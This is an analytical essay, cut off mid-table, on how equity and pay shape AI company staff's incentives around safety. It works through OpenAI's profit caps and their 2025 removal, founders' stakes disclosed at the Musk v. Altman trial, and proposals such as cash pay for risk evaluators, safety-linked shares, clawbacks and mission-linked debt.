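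First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as its progress made investing less risky. It negotiated the cap individually with each investor or employee in advance.

Two other rules protected the mission. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the mission might conflict with the interests of investors and employees.

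It's much less clear how the limits worked for employees. A multiple of the money invested makes sense for an investor, but most employees invest nothing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that he had put in no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). A multiple of his investment would have been zero, so any limit on his profits must have been based on something else, perhaps the value of his units when he received them. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public statements about the caps, does not establish the rule for employees either.

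### Payouts below and above the cap

An investor who puts in an amount I, with a limit of m times that amount, receives the smaller of

s × V and m × I

where s is the fraction of the company the investor owns and V is the company's value. The nonprofit receives the rest of s × V, if there is any.

In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment in the first round could return at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it grew to $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $500 million. The limit was so high that some people doubted it would make OpenAI any different from other AI startups.

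The company valuation at which a cap takes effect depends on when the investor joined. Suppose someone invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, an invented figure, and later share issues halved their stake. A cap of 100 times the original investment would begin to reduce their payout once the company was worth $600 billion.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes a similar calculation for Microsoft. A hundred times its $13 billion investment is $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap reduced Microsoft's profits. Microsoft owned only part of OpenAI, so the company would have to be worth far more than $1.3 trillion. With the 27% stake Microsoft held after the restructuring, the figure would be about $4.8 trillion.

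But Microsoft's cap was probably much lower. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to OpenAI, Microsoft was not part of the first round and later investors would have different caps. The return on Microsoft's first $1 billion was rumored to be capped at 20 times the investment. If the same multiple had applied to all $13 billion, the cap would have been $260 billion. A 27% stake would be worth that much at a valuation of about $960 billion, well below the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI is now seeking.

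### How a cap changes a holder's incentives

In the earlier example of a risky release, an employee owned 0.025% of a company worth $1 trillion, a stake of $250 million. A successful release would add $25 million to the stake, and a disaster would make it worthless. The table shows how a cap would change the probability of disaster at which this employee breaks even on average.

| Limit on the employee's payout | Gain if the release succeeds | Risk of disaster at which the employee breaks even |
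|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | 9.1% |
| $260 million | $10 million | 3.8% |
| $250 million | nothing | 0% |

A limit of $500 million makes no difference because the employee would still keep the whole gain. A limit of $260 million makes them much more cautious, but still not as cautious as the public interest requires. On average, the release harms the world if the risk is above about 1.6%. With a limit of $250 million, the employee can't gain from the release and could lose a large amount of money.

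An employee at the limit could still get richer if the cap were removed. If they expected their stake to grow to $750 million, removal would be worth $500 million to them. Investors in the same position would also have reason to ask for it. Pressure to remove a cap is therefore likely to grow just as the cap begins to discourage risk. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had found it hard to resist investors and staff when both groups wanted the same thing.

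### Objections to caps

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss writes that OpenAI's caps were meant to share the company's wealth with the public and to make investors and staff less likely to put profit ahead of safety. He doubts that caps reliably do the second.

One reason is that large technology companies often invest for strategic advantages, such as early access to a startup's technology or new demand for their own products. In 2023, 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups worldwide came from deals that included corporate investors. In a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units, only 11% put financial goals above strategic ones. A cap wouldn't stop such an investor from pressing for faster development.

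This objection applies much less to employees, most of whom can profit from the company only through salary and equity. A cap set close to the value of their stakes could affect them more than it affects Microsoft.

Weiss also argues that people with capped returns may oppose safety measures that are good for both the company and the public. In one example, two people each own half of a startup worth $100 million, and either can veto a new safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An owner without a cap can expect to gain $2.5 million on average. If the other owner's stake were capped at $50 million, that owner would gain nothing if the company's value rose but lose $5 million if it fell, and would therefore have a financial reason to veto the feature.

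The same caution leads the employee at the cap to oppose the risky release. Whether this caution helps the public depends on which option is the bigger financial gamble. Releasing a powerful new model will often be a bigger gamble than testing it for another month, so a cap could still do more good than harm. But waiting is also a financial risk if a competitor might take the company's customers.

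Caps may also put off the investors and staff that a responsible company needs. Weiss thinks a few elite startups have enough bargaining power to cap returns anyway, but that most AI startups do not.

### Changes to the caps before 2025

According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning for new investors. Someone who invested $10 million with a cap of nine times that amount could receive at most $90 million. These later investors could reach their caps long before the first-round investors.

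In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 249 times after five years and 619 times after ten. An investor still below the cap whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change when the forum post appeared.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

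By late 2024, investors wanted more than a gradual increase in the profit cap. Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have given up full control of the business in exchange for a large shareholding.

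The plan needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based. A state attorney general is often the only person outside a nonprofit who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter of April 2025, urged both officials to block the plan, arguing that it would remove most of the safeguards that OpenAI itself had called important to its charitable purpose. The letter's signatories included former employees and at least three Nobel laureates.

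OpenAI revised the plan on May 5, 2025, in response to critics. The nonprofit would keep control, but the caps would still be removed, Weiss reports. On October 28, OpenAI announced that it had completed the restructuring, and both attorneys general indicated that they would not object to the terms it had presented.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received rights to more shares. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth $140.2 billion and these rights were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

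The restructuring gave the nonprofit a quarter of the company at any valuation instead of everything above the caps. To see what this exchange could mean, suppose that the old limits added up to $1 trillion and that the nonprofit would have received nothing until everyone else had reached theirs. Leaving aside dilution and the rights to more shares, its stake would be worth:

| Value of OpenAI | Under the caps | With 26% of the shares |
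|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off after the restructuring if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse off above that. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. In that case, the exchange would cost the nonprofit most of what it would have received. The rights to more shares could make up part of the difference, but PitchBook (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares they cover.

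### What removing the caps was worth to early holders

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the total gain, because the individual caps are private. The next table gives two invented examples of a $10 million investment. The first investor bought in at a $3 billion valuation, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, and later share issues halved the stake. The second bought in at a $29 billion valuation, with returns capped at nine times the investment, and later share issues reduced the stake by a quarter.

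| Value of OpenAI | First investor's stake | Gain from removing a $1 billion limit | Second investor's stake | Gain from removing a $90 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $833 million | nothing yet | $129 million | $39 million |
| $852 billion | $1.42 billion | $420 million | $220 million | $130 million |
| $1.25 trillion | $2.08 billion | $1.08 billion | $323 million | $233 million |

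At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the first investor hadn't reached the cap, so removing it was valuable only because the company might keep growing. The second investor gained immediately from the removal. Later investors may therefore have had a more urgent reason than the earliest ones to want the caps removed.

These figures assume that investors kept the same fraction of the company when they received their new shares. OpenAI could have given some of them fewer shares in return for removing the caps on their returns, which would have reduced their gain. Microsoft's stake did fall in the restructuring.

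Early employees probably gained from the removal of the caps too, since OpenAI announced in 2019 that their returns were limited. An employee's gain could be anything from nothing to most of their stake's value, depending on the limit they had privately agreed with OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI removed the caps

The $6.6 billion funding round is the best evidence that investors demanded the change, because they reportedly made their investment conditional on it. It also suggests that the caps were a real constraint, since, as Weiss points out, investors would have had little reason to press for their removal if the limits had been too high to matter.

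OpenAI also needed far more money than it had expected in 2019. By May 2026, it had raised well over $100 billion since launching ChatGPT. PitchBook put its commitments to buy computing power at $80 billion for 2028, more than its projected revenue of about $62 billion for that year. According to Fortune, Altman has said "We need lots of capital" and mentioned a stock market listing as one way to get it. Individually negotiated caps would make a listing awkward, because public investors expect every share of the same class to have the same rights.

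This is a reasonable argument for simpler shares, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had to remove every cap. OpenAI had already attracted $13 billion from Microsoft under the old structure. It could perhaps have offered new investors uncapped shares while keeping the limits on units held by early investors and staff. They had accepted those limits, and removing them brought in no new money by itself. But investors had asked for a simpler structure, and with two classes of owners, OpenAI might have found it harder to keep staff whose shares could no longer rise in value.

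OpenAI's main defense is that the nonprofit came out of the restructuring very rich and still in control. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI's lawyers told the court in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. That is a lot of money for public purposes, though most of it exists only as shares in OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that the nonprofit gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of its holdings at the end of the year. It had held the new shares for only two months by then, so this is weak evidence of how much it will give in the future.

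### Founders' interests and *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had won his support by promising a nonprofit and then created a business to enrich themselves. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He asked for $150 billion in damages, the removal of both men and OpenAI's return to nonprofit status. OpenAI replied that Musk wanted to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI, and that he had favored a for-profit structure in OpenAI's early years.

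Michigan Public (2026) reported that in May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. According to Fortune (2026), she suggested that Musk might struggle in his planned appeal because substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The court never decided whether the founders had enriched themselves improperly, so that remains an allegation, but the trial produced sworn evidence about what they owned.

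Greg Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. He also had a stake in the fusion energy company Helion, and he owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). In 2017, Altman gave him part of the Altman family's investment office, worth $10 million at the time. Musk's lawyers argued that these ties could have led Brockman to support Altman's plans. When they asked about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't "say it quite like that".

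Musk's lawyers also confronted Brockman with a journal entry from 2017, when the founders discussed creating a for-profit arm. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), he had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about his own wealth at the time, but not that this determined the company's structure. In 2019, he and Ilya Sutskever wrote the announcement that set limits on what investors and employees could earn.

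Ilya Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). His vested equity was worth about $4 billion in November 2023, and OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since then, so his share of the company must have fallen a great deal. Dilution and share sales are possible reasons.

Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI". At the trial, he confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran when he cofounded OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer challenged him for not telling the Senate about this interest. Altman also testified that he had given OpenAI $3.75 million when it started and given early employees equity interests that he owned,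 worth several times that amount.

*Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) reported that in September 2024 OpenAI was considering giving Sam Altman 7% of the company. The stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. A source said that investors were "pushing hard" for it and that Altman was resisting. Board chair Bret Taylor said that directors had discussed equity for Altman but not any specific amount.

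Altman can also profit from OpenAI's business through his investments in companies that deal with it. According to Oninvest, Musk's lawyers showed the court that Altman had more than $2 billion in such companies, including $1.7 billion in Helion. A large contract with OpenAI could make Helion more valuable even if it were a bad deal for OpenAI's own shareholders. Weiss warns about this kind of interest because a cap on equity doesn't limit it. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were exploring ways to work together, but he kept his financial interest.

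Altman discussed his lack of equity again in a Vanity Fair interview. He said that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). With no direct stake, he would lose much less from such a fall than Brockman would. But he led OpenAI while it removed the caps, so a chief executive doesn't need a large shareholding to give investors what they want. The board could still grant him a 7% stake, which would be worth $87.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI would have to disclose the grant in the public filing for its stock market listing.

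## Paying staff differently: cash, safety-linked shares and debt

Instead of capping the returns on employees' equity, a company could pay staff in cash, shares tied to safety results, or money that arrives years later. Three tests help to judge these schemes. If pay depends on safety, someone must be able to measure safety. If pay depends on what happens over some period, that period must be long enough for the danger to show. Recruits must also accept the terms while competitors offer them ordinary shares.

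### Cash for risk evaluators

The simplest proposal covers only risk evaluators. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) argues that the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release should be paid in cash. Scholl points out that these people, like nearly all staff at AI companies, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so evaluators could lose a huge sum by warning that a model is dangerous.

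Cash avoids the first two tests, because staff receive it on payday whatever the safety results are. It would remove the most direct financial reason to play down a risk, but it can't remove every bias. In the experiments on self-serving judgment, agents on a flat fee still favored their own side.

The case against paying in cash is that colleagues take a warning more seriously when it could cost the speaker money. They may also see an evaluator without shares as an outsider who doesn't care whether the company succeeds.

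Suppose a company plans 100 launches, 10 of which are dangerous, and its evaluators object more readily if they don't own shares.

| | Evaluators without shares | Evaluators with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 10 dangerous launches | 9 | 6 |
| Objections to the 90 safe launches | 18 | 3 |
| Proportion of objections that are right | 33% | 67% |

An objection from a shareholder is twice as likely to be right as one from a cash-paid evaluator, but shareholders miss four dangerous launches and cash-paid evaluators miss one. If managers act on every objection from shareholders but only half of those from cash-paid evaluators, the shareholders stop six dangerous launches and the cash-paid evaluators stop four or five. If the company must delay a launch whenever an evaluator objects, the cash-paid evaluators stop nine.

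So the argument for giving evaluators shares is strongest at a company whose managers are free to ignore them. A better process would have evaluators estimate the risk and then follow rules written in advance, so that decisions didn't depend on anyone's loyalty or personal sacrifice. Such rules are hard to write because test results are often ambiguous, and in the example they would also delay 18 safe launches. A company could compromise by letting managers overrule an objection only if they first record their reasons, as *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends. With that rule, cash looks like a better way to pay evaluators than shares.

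### What cash would cost

Suppose an engineer earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost the company $600,000 a year. Doing this for 1,000 such employees would cost $600 million a year, but doing it only for 50 evaluators on the same pay would cost $30 million.

A young startup may not have the roughly $30 million needed to pay 50 evaluators in cash for a year, but Anthropic does. It had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators' pay would use less than 1% of that half-year's cash flow. Extending the same terms to all 5,300 employees would cost about $3.2 billion a year, a serious expense for a company that has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

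Recruits might still refuse an equal amount of cash if they expected the shares to rise. The hypothetical later hire's $500,000 grant, for example, was worth $2.1 million at the listing. A company could offer evaluators extra cash, and even doubling the amount would bring the cost for 50 people to only $60 million a year. Candidates also want the jobs enough to pay for coaching, Fortune (2026) reported. A company should therefore be able to fill most evaluation jobs for cash, though the few researchers with rare technical skills could easily get equity elsewhere.

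### Who counts as an evaluator

The cost stays low only if the group stays small, and it isn't obvious whom to include. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the work. But as Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

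Paying only the testers in cash might make their estimates more honest, but Dario Amodei, who helps make the final decision, would still have a conflict of interest because his stake is worth about $20 billion. In the earlier example of a risky release, shareholders could expect to gain 4.5% of the company's value, which would be $900 million for him.

The list of staff paid in cash could also grow to include the engineers who decide how much time to leave for tests and the managers who decide which results go into a report. If the company leaves them out, equity can still influence the evidence, but including them could bring the number paid in cash into the hundreds. People also change jobs, and an evaluator who hopes to join a research team and receive shares there has a reason to stay on good terms with that team.

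### Shares that evaluators already own

Switching future pay to cash would do almost nothing to reduce an early employee's conflict of interest. In the earlier example, an employee with a $250 million stake could expect to gain $11.25 million from the release. A new $600,000 grant would add about $27,000 to that. To remove the conflict, the employee would have to get rid of the old shares.

Other professions require this. American rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and FDA staff generally can't own shares in the drug companies they regulate. Government officials who have to sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest can often postpone the tax on their gains by putting the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. Employees of AI companies can't postpone the tax this way, and could owe tens of millions of dollars on a large sale. They may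 not be able to sell at all if the company is private or their shares are in a lock-up.

An AI company could let evaluators sell their shares early, or it could buy the shares itself at a price an outsider sets. It could also give evaluation jobs only to people who have never held much equity, but it would lose the judgment of its most experienced staff. Whichever it chose, it would need to forbid evaluators from using their cash to buy shares on the stock market.

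No leading AI company is publicly known to pay its evaluators this way. A reader of Scholl's proposal commented that it looks easy to implement, so seeing whether companies adopt it would make their incentives more obvious. More than two years of inaction is some evidence that they don't see the conflict as serious or don't want to admit it exists. They may also have concluded that separate pay would divide their staff. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators. If an outside body pays these evaluators and they own no Anthropic shares, they could meet Scholl's aim without any change to employees' pay.

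### How safety-linked shares would pay out

Paying staff in cash instead of shares removes a reward for taking risks. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers going further and rewarding safety through performance share units. These are promises of shares, and the number staff receive depends on results, usually over three years. Staff would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not.

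If the target grant is N shares and a fraction w of it depends on safety, the employee receives

N × (1 − w + w × score)

where a score of 1 means that the company met its goals. Take a grant of 10,000 shares with a fifth of it linked to safety, at Anthropic's listing price of $83.

| Safety score | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | $664,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $830,000 |
| 1.5 | 11,000 | $913,000 |

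A total failure on safety costs this employee $166,000. But they still gain if the price of their remaining shares rises, so a dangerous shortcut that raised the price by more than 25% would leave them better off even with a safety score of zero. In general, the price rise that cancels out the penalty is w / (1 − w), where w is the fraction of the grant linked to safety. If half the grant were linked to safety, the price would have to double.

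The formula doesn't account for the employee's other assets. For someone with another $250 million in ordinary shares, a price rise of less than 0.1% would make up the $166,000. Safety-linked grants could therefore influence recent recruits, since the grants might be a large part of their wealth, but would barely affect early holders.

### Evidence from environmental and social targets

Many large companies already link executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as lower emissions or fewer injuries, but the rewards can be small. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) describes Microsoft's plan for Satya Nadella. In the 2022 fiscal year, 10% of his $7.5 million target bonus depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board decided that he had greatly exceeded its expectations and paid 165% of that portion, or about $1.24 million, which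 was a little over 2% of his nearly $55 million in total pay.

Such small weights are normal. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, found that 52.6% of 97 of the largest American companies used ESG goals in their chief executives' pay for 2020. Only about a quarter of the companies using ESG goals disclosed the goals' weight, which was usually between 1.5% and 3%. The legal scholar David Walker made a similar criticism in *The Economic (In)Significance of Executive Pay ESG Incentives* (2022). At a weight of 2.5%, a shortcut that raised the share price by 2.6% would cancel the penalty in the formula above.

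Executives also nearly always meet these goals. Badawi and Bartlett studied the reports that S&P 500 companies sent to shareholders in 2023. Of the 247 firms that disclosed their results on the ESG goals in their bonus plans, only 6 missed all of them, and 76% met or beat every one. By contrast, executives missed all of their financial targets 22% of the time.

Firms that met every goal did not have better ESG ratings before or afterward, and their shareholders were more likely to vote against the executives' pay. These results suggest that the firms were not simply very good at reaching ambitious goals, and Badawi and Bartlett conclude that firms may choose goals they expect to meet. The evidence is not conclusive because, as they acknowledge, the ratings could be poor measures.

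The study's most useful finding for AI is that over a third of the 59 firms that missed at least one goal missed one for worker safety. These safety goals were typically based on the injury rate that firms report to the US government. Firms seem to find it harder to guarantee success when a regulator defines the measure.

Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024) report more hopeful results for such goals in *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*. They studied most listed American firms from 2006 to 2021 and compared pay plans that used a number and a fixed formula with plans that relied on vague aims or the board's judgment. Firms with precise emissions goals had 20% lower greenhouse gas emissions relative to their size, while firms with vague goals showed no improvement. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, cites separate research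 in which emissions fell after companies linked pay to climate goals. Michaely and colleagues warn that their study can't prove that the pay caused the improvement, since a firm may adopt a goal because it already plans to cut emissions.

For goals that are hard to measure, such as developing talent, both kinds of plan were associated with better ratings. But chief executives with vague plans for such goals also earned 6.4% more than those without ESG goals, and neither financial nor social results explained the difference. A company that rewarded staff for "responsible AI development" could have the same problem.

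### Whether anyone can measure AI safety

Emissions happen every day, so an executive can cut them and see the result within a year, but a catastrophe may never happen even at a reckless company. Suppose staff receive $1 million in shares if there is no catastrophe within three years. The expected payout is $997,000 at a company with a 0.1% risk each year and $941,000 at a company with a 2% risk. The $56,000 difference is a weak incentive, and staff at the reckless company would still have a 94% chance of being paid in full.

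A company could reward things that happen more often, such as finishing every planned test before release or fixing known weaknesses within a month. Staff might then focus on these tasks and neglect dangers no one had thought to measure, which is the main problem Bebchuk and Tallarita see in narrow goals. A bonus for having few incidents would also encourage people to hide them. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents could help, because hiding one would become illegal and every company would use the same definition.

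*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that a board's compensation committee would normally decide the score, but a board that had drifted from the mission could easily distort it. The chapter favors giving the job to an outside body similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also says that shares earned over three years are unlikely to influence a researcher whose work might contribute to a disaster decades later.

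### Plans at Microsoft, Anthropic and SpaceX

Microsoft has come closest to testing safety-linked pay. After state-backed hackers broke into its systems, it announced in 2024 that senior executives' pay would depend partly on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance portion of each executive's bonus. That year, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the breaches, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock. No study has established whether the plan made Microsoft's products more secure.

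In its latest awards to its leaders, in 2026, Anthropic granted Dario and Daniela Amodei about 2.9 million restricted stock units each, worth roughly $244 million per person at the listing price. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that these vest every quarter over several years if the pair stay at the company. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, which carries a Reuters report, lists staying and the stock market listing among the conditions. Neither article mentions a condition about safety.

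Boards can attach unusual conditions to share awards. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, it promised Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, Gerut reports. One requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space. Both also depend on SpaceX's market value, so Musk can't earn either award by reaching the physical goal alone. An AI company that copied this design for safety goals would reward staff for meeting them only if its market value also grew.

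### Holding periods and clawbacks

A longer delay before staff can sell their shares gives hidden harm more time to appear. A company can lengthen the delay by vesting shares more slowly, but then employees who resign in protest lose more unvested shares. It could instead let shares vest on the normal schedule and forbid their sale for, say, ten years. Employees who left would keep their vested shares and still lose money if the company's earlier conduct caused a scandal.

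Banks provide evidence on both sides. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both banks collapsed in 2008. The executives lost a lot on their remaining shares, but a long ban on selling would have cost them much more.

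*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, gives reason to doubt that a ban would have changed their decisions. Bank chief executives generally didn't sell their shares before the crisis, and lost about $30 million each on average. This suggests they didn't see the crisis coming, in which case having more to lose wouldn't have led them to change course. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and some results suggest they did worse.

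A clawback lets a company recover pay after it discovers a problem. Wells Fargo used one after regulators found that its staff had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. By 2017, the board had taken back about $69 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network. Most of the total came from canceling shares and options, which is much easier than collecting money that someone has already spent.

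Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses when the companies correct the financial results the bonuses were based on. The rule covers the previous three years and applies even to executives who did nothing wrong. But it doesn't cover shares that vest with time alone, and a dangerous model wouldn't trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong. An AI company that wanted to recover pay after a safety failure would have to write its own clause.

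Staff would have good reason to fear such a clause. OpenAI's old power to cancel vested equity discouraged criticism, even though the company says it never used that power. A clawback for "conduct that harms the mission" could give managers the same power over whistleblowers. A safer version would list specific acts, such as falsifying a test result, and let an outside arbitrator decide whether an employee had committed them.

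### Deferred pay that ranks as debt

A company can also promise to pay an employee a fixed sum years later, which economists call inside debt. If the company goes bankrupt first, the employee becomes one of its unpaid creditors and may get little or nothing. The employee gains nothing extra when the company does better than expected but can lose the whole sum if it fails, which is the opposite of a new stock option's payoff.

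In the earlier example, the release had a 5% chance of destroying the company and would otherwise raise its value by 10%. An employee with shares worth E and deferred pay worth D can expect to gain

0.95 × 0.1E − 0.05 × (E + D) = 0.045E − 0.05D

This is negative if D is more than 0.9 times E, so an employee with $2 million in shares would oppose the release if they also had more than $1.8 million in deferred pay. The harm to outsiders is five times the value of the company, so the deferred pay would have to be five times the value of the employee's shares to make them as cautious as the public interest requires at every level of risk. That is conceivable for a recent recruit, but an early employee with $250 million in shares would need $1.25 billion in deferred pay.

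Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2015) that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis that followed. The debt may not have caused the caution, since cautious executives may have chosen to leave more of their pay in the bank.

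Inside debt also suits AI imperfectly, because it discourages only risks that could bankrupt the company. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank could release a model that did enormous harm to other people and still pay its debts.

In 2014, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a solution to a similar problem at large banks, which were easily surviving their fines while shareholders bore the cost. He suggested holding back part of the pay of senior managers and other risk-takers for as long as a decade and using it to pay any large fine. Colleagues would then have a reason to stop misconduct early. But after misconduct had happened, they would also have a reason to keep quiet until they were paid, so an AI company that tried this would need to exempt anyone who reported the problem from losing their held-back pay.

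Recruits would want extra pay for waiting. Someone who expects to earn 10% a year on investments values $1 million in ten years at about $386,000 today. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes very long vesting periods as infeasible for this reason. Deferring a fifth of a large pay package seems more realistic, especially for senior staff who already have plenty of cash, but it would give them a weaker incentive.

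### Debt linked to the mission

A startup that wants to pay everyone in cash has to raise the money. Ordinary investors want shares in return, and ordinary lenders want security. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes two kinds of debt that might provide the money instead. Both would let a company pay staff without giving them equity and would make it expensive to abandon the mission.

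The legal scholar Dorothy Lund proposed the first kind, the corporate social responsibility bond. The company borrows money, agrees on a social goal with the lender, and repays the loan only if it misses the goal. A startup could borrow $50 million this way and pay 100 people $500,000 each in cash. The shareholders would be $50 million worse off if the company missed the goal, so they would have a reason to support it.

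The bond has to be very large to influence a very large company. In the example of the risky release, shareholders would expect to gain $45 billion if there were no bond. If the release broke the agreement, the company would have to repay the bond in the 95% of cases where it survived, so the release would stop being profitable for shareholders only if the bond were larger than about $47 billion. The lender would have to be willing to lose all of that money if the company behaved well, which would make the lender in effect a donor.

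Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean proposed the second kind, which they call flexible low-yield (FLY) paper. It is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose a startup worth $1 billion borrows $50 million at 2% when the market rate is 12%. It saves $5 million a year in interest. If it abandons the mission, the lenders receive 20% of the company instead of their $50 million. The existing owners' shares lose about 16% of their value, or $160,000 for an employee with $1 million in shares.

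Those owners would still gain if abandoning the mission raised the company's value by more than 20%. The lenders would do even better, because they would exchange a $50 million loan for shares worth over $200 million. Lenders who accepted a low interest rate out of concern for the mission would therefore profit if the company abandoned it. If they sold the loan to an ordinary investment fund, the fund might welcome the company abandoning its mission or press it to do so.

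Both contracts also need a precise definition of failure. When OpenAI removed its caps on returns, it kept the same stated mission and the nonprofit kept control. A lender could have argued that removing the caps abandoned the original promise, while the company could have said that it was fulfilling the promise more effectively. Settling the dispute in court might take years, and a startup that lost might have no money left to repay a bond.

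Willing lenders are scarce because a private startup can't sell these bonds to the general public, and only some wealthy people and institutions would accept a low return or none. But a company wouldn't need to raise its whole budget this way. A single large foundation could lend $30 million a year to pay evaluators, and a startup that paid them with this money from the beginning would never have to persuade them to give up a fortune in shares.

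## Giving the gains away: pledges, matched donations and company funds

Anthropic's cofounders hold fortunes in shares and have promised to give most of the money away. If they do, they will have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But donors who care about what their gifts will fund may still want the price to rise as far as possible.

### What a gift changes for the giver

Each of the seven cofounders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price of $83, that stake is worth $19.9 billion. A cofounder who gives away 80% keeps 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion. In the earlier example of a risky release, the gift would cut this cofounder's expected gain from about $900 million to about $180 million but wouldn't change the level of risk at which they break even.

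Someone with $4 billion can already buy almost anything, so the donations may be their main remaining reason to want a higher price. As long as the charity keeps the shares, the donor's interest depends on how much they value its money compared with their own:

| Value to the donor of $1 held by the charity | Number of shares the donor in effect cares about |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 million |
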